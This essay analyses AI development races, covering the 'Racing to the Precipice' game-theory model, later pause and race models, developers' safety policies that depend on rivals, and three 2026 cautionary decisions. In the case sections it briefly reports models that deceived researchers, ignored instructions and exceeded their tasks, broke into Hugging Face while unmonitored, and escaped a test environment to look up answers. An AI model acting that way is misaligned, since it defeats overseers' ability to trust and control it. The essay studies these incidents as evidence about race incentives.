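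A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Once the teams have chosen, luck does not affect who wins, so no team can gain from variance.

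Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins 1/n of the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

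s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%.

When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful, and the most capable team still wins.

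When every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the second team and losing only 0.4, so it would overtake. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, winning and losing are both worth about 0.3 to the second team, so it has no reason to overtake.

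The table shows the chance of a disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all increase the danger in this model, while making capability more important reduces it. With two teams, maximum enmity and public information, raising μ (the importance of capability) from 2 to 5 lowers the chance of a disaster from 42% to 19%.

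Two of these patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when information is private and capability matters a lot. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

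Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case with no information, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 watch each other's scores on public leaderboards, so they are probably closer to the case with full information.

### Leaders and trailing teams in the model

When each team's capability is private information, trailing teams take more risk. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity have capabilities of 0.5 and 1.5. The weaker one chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the stronger one 0.75. The weaker team still loses, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the weaker team's low safety level does harm only indirectly. The stronger team can't see how weak its rival is, so it gives up some safety to stay ahead.

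With public information, the danger depends on how close the second team is. A leader with no lead takes no precautions, and one whose lead is at least e takes every precaution. Playing safe protects a lead in a tournament, but here precautions use it up, so only a team that is well ahead can take them and stay in front.

The danger may be greater than the model suggests, because the model assumes that the winning team suffers as much from a disaster as everyone else. If teams felt only half of that loss, the formula for the no-information case would give half as much safety. Five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

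The race also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With five teams, public information and the same values of μ and e, that payoff is about 0.07, but it would be 0.20 if all five could commit to complete safety. A windfall clause, under which the winner promises to share very large profits, would make losing less bad. If it reduced enmity from 1 to 0.5, the chance of a disaster would fall from 67% to 45%.

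Some later models replace the single decision with many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay for them and advance more slowly than those who don't. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds that developers share the market's benefits each round in proportion to their speed. A developer that advances 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival earns 60% of those benefits before anyone wins. The chance of a disaster rises with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

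### A model in which level rivals can both pause

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a different result about close races. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances.

In "Racing to the Precipice", two tied teams with public information take no precautions. In the newer model, two tied firms can both pause if they are not too far above the threshold. This is probably because teams in the older model choose only once, while firms in the newer one can keep responding to each other, so if one firm resumes development, its rival may soon do the same.

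If the firms are too far above the threshold, they race instead. Suppose they are six months of full-speed work above it, and safety research raises the threshold at half that speed. A joint pause would have to last a year for the threshold to catch up, or two years if the firms were a year above it.

Pausing becomes more attractive when safety research is faster, when the danger is greater and when firms care more about the future. But at intermediate levels of danger, pausing and racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Even very fast safety research doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium.

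*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares racing with coordination in a scenario with three companies. In every case it reports, removing the contest first closes most of the gap between the two. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, or 25% in a milder version. These figures are illustrative, not estimated, so the model is better evidence about how the incentives work than about the size of the danger.

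### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written policies that let them respond to a less careful rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified those safeguards.

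When it published this version, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

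In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published the next month, still linked to the 2025 version when it rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz says the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company had released one first. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

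The new policy also requires regular risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that these should disclose when a model is dangerous in itself but adds little to the danger from rivals' models. The distinction is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can use an equally capable one. But small additions can accumulate. If five developers each accept an extra, independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the extra chance of at least one disaster is almost 5%.

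Provisions like these could make trailing developers less careful than leaders, even if both have identical policies, because a developer that reaches a dangerous capability six months after the first may have several rivals' releases to cite, while the first had none.

### OpenAI cancels a release

In three decisions from late 2026, developers accepted a setback for the sake of safety. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

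Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal account of tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

Safety and commercial interest may have favored the same decision, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, and later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

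The company was also under pressure after an accident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It then paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. It also made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing, so a ten-week run takes about twelve weeks on the same hardware.

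OpenAI therefore went from too little monitoring to expensive precautions within a few months. The accident explains that change better than OpenAI's place in the race does.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was behind the leading American companies when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It planned to publish the model's weights, the files needed to run or modify it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

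The table shows Moonshot's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

On this test, the cuts put Moonshot's model behind the one from DeepSeek, a rival that also publishes its weights. Moonshot gave up a higher score even though it was a trailing developer, which is the opposite of what a simple race model predicts.

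The sacrifice was limited, however. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking, so the released model was still far better at it than its predecessor. Customers who want help with ordinary programming may not have noticed the cuts. The model scored 65.7% on a coding test, again by Moonshot's figures, just below the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August its previous model had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find the answers online. Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake would have been permanent.

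### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic was at or near the top when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said this was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued for slower development but against stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

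Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier example, losing six weeks of a three-month lead would lower the leader's chance of finishing first from 76% to 65%.

But a delay in one training run does not necessarily delay a company's progress by the same amount, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though this was probably slightly too low. Losing three days would set the leader in the example back by less than one percentage point.

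Lifland thought another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland's model implies that continuing this as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

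Commenters on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested other motives. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of initial training and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. Another suspected that Anthropic was less worried about Chinese rivals because they had started to fall behind. That would fit "Racing to the Precipice", in which a longer lead allows more safety, but it is an outsider's guess. The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had good reason to reassure investors and regulators.

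Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that rival companies became more interested in the practice when those recruits told them so. If this is right, caution can help a developer compete instead of making it fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing, Anthropic also encourages others to race, and that it could set an example from second place.

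The delay is not a case of lock-in, because Anthropic accepted a later date, not a more predictable one.

### Why the cases don't answer the question

In all three cases, a developer chose caution, whether it was ahead or behind. The cases show that developers sometimes give something up for safety despite competition, but not whether they give up less when they are behind. To find out, we would need to compare the same developer's choices when it was ahead and when it was behind, as the weightlifting study did with athletes.

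Developers are also more likely to announce a precaution than a shortcut. OpenAI's failure to monitor its model became known after a break-in. Other developers may have skipped similar work without an accident, and nobody outside would know. Amodei wants the law to require that outside evaluators have the same access as employees, which might eventually provide a less selective record.

None of the three decisions was a bet on an untried method, so they don't test tournament theory's main prediction. Such bets are usually secret until they succeed. A trailing developer that announces a breakthrough may have gambled and won, but to test the prediction we would also have to count the gambles that failed.

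The contest between AI developers is harder to study than a year of fund management. A fund's ranking closes on 31 December, and its returns up to June are public. AI developers have no agreed finishing date, and their positions depend on which test is used. On the coding test that Moonshot reported, its model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2%, although Moonshot was supposedly behind. An AI developer may not know whether it is ahead, or whether its lead is large enough to be worth protecting.

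Developers also compete for several prizes, namely subscribers, business customers, researchers and people who want models they can download. Moonshot can trail the American companies overall and still be close to first among developers that publish their weights. It then has something to lose from a failed gamble, unlike a losing hockey team that will get no points anyway.

These conditions could change. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement. If developers came to believe that the first company to do this would win everything, they would be competing for one prize with little time left. A trailing developer would then have more reason to gamble, and every developer would have more reason to cut corners.
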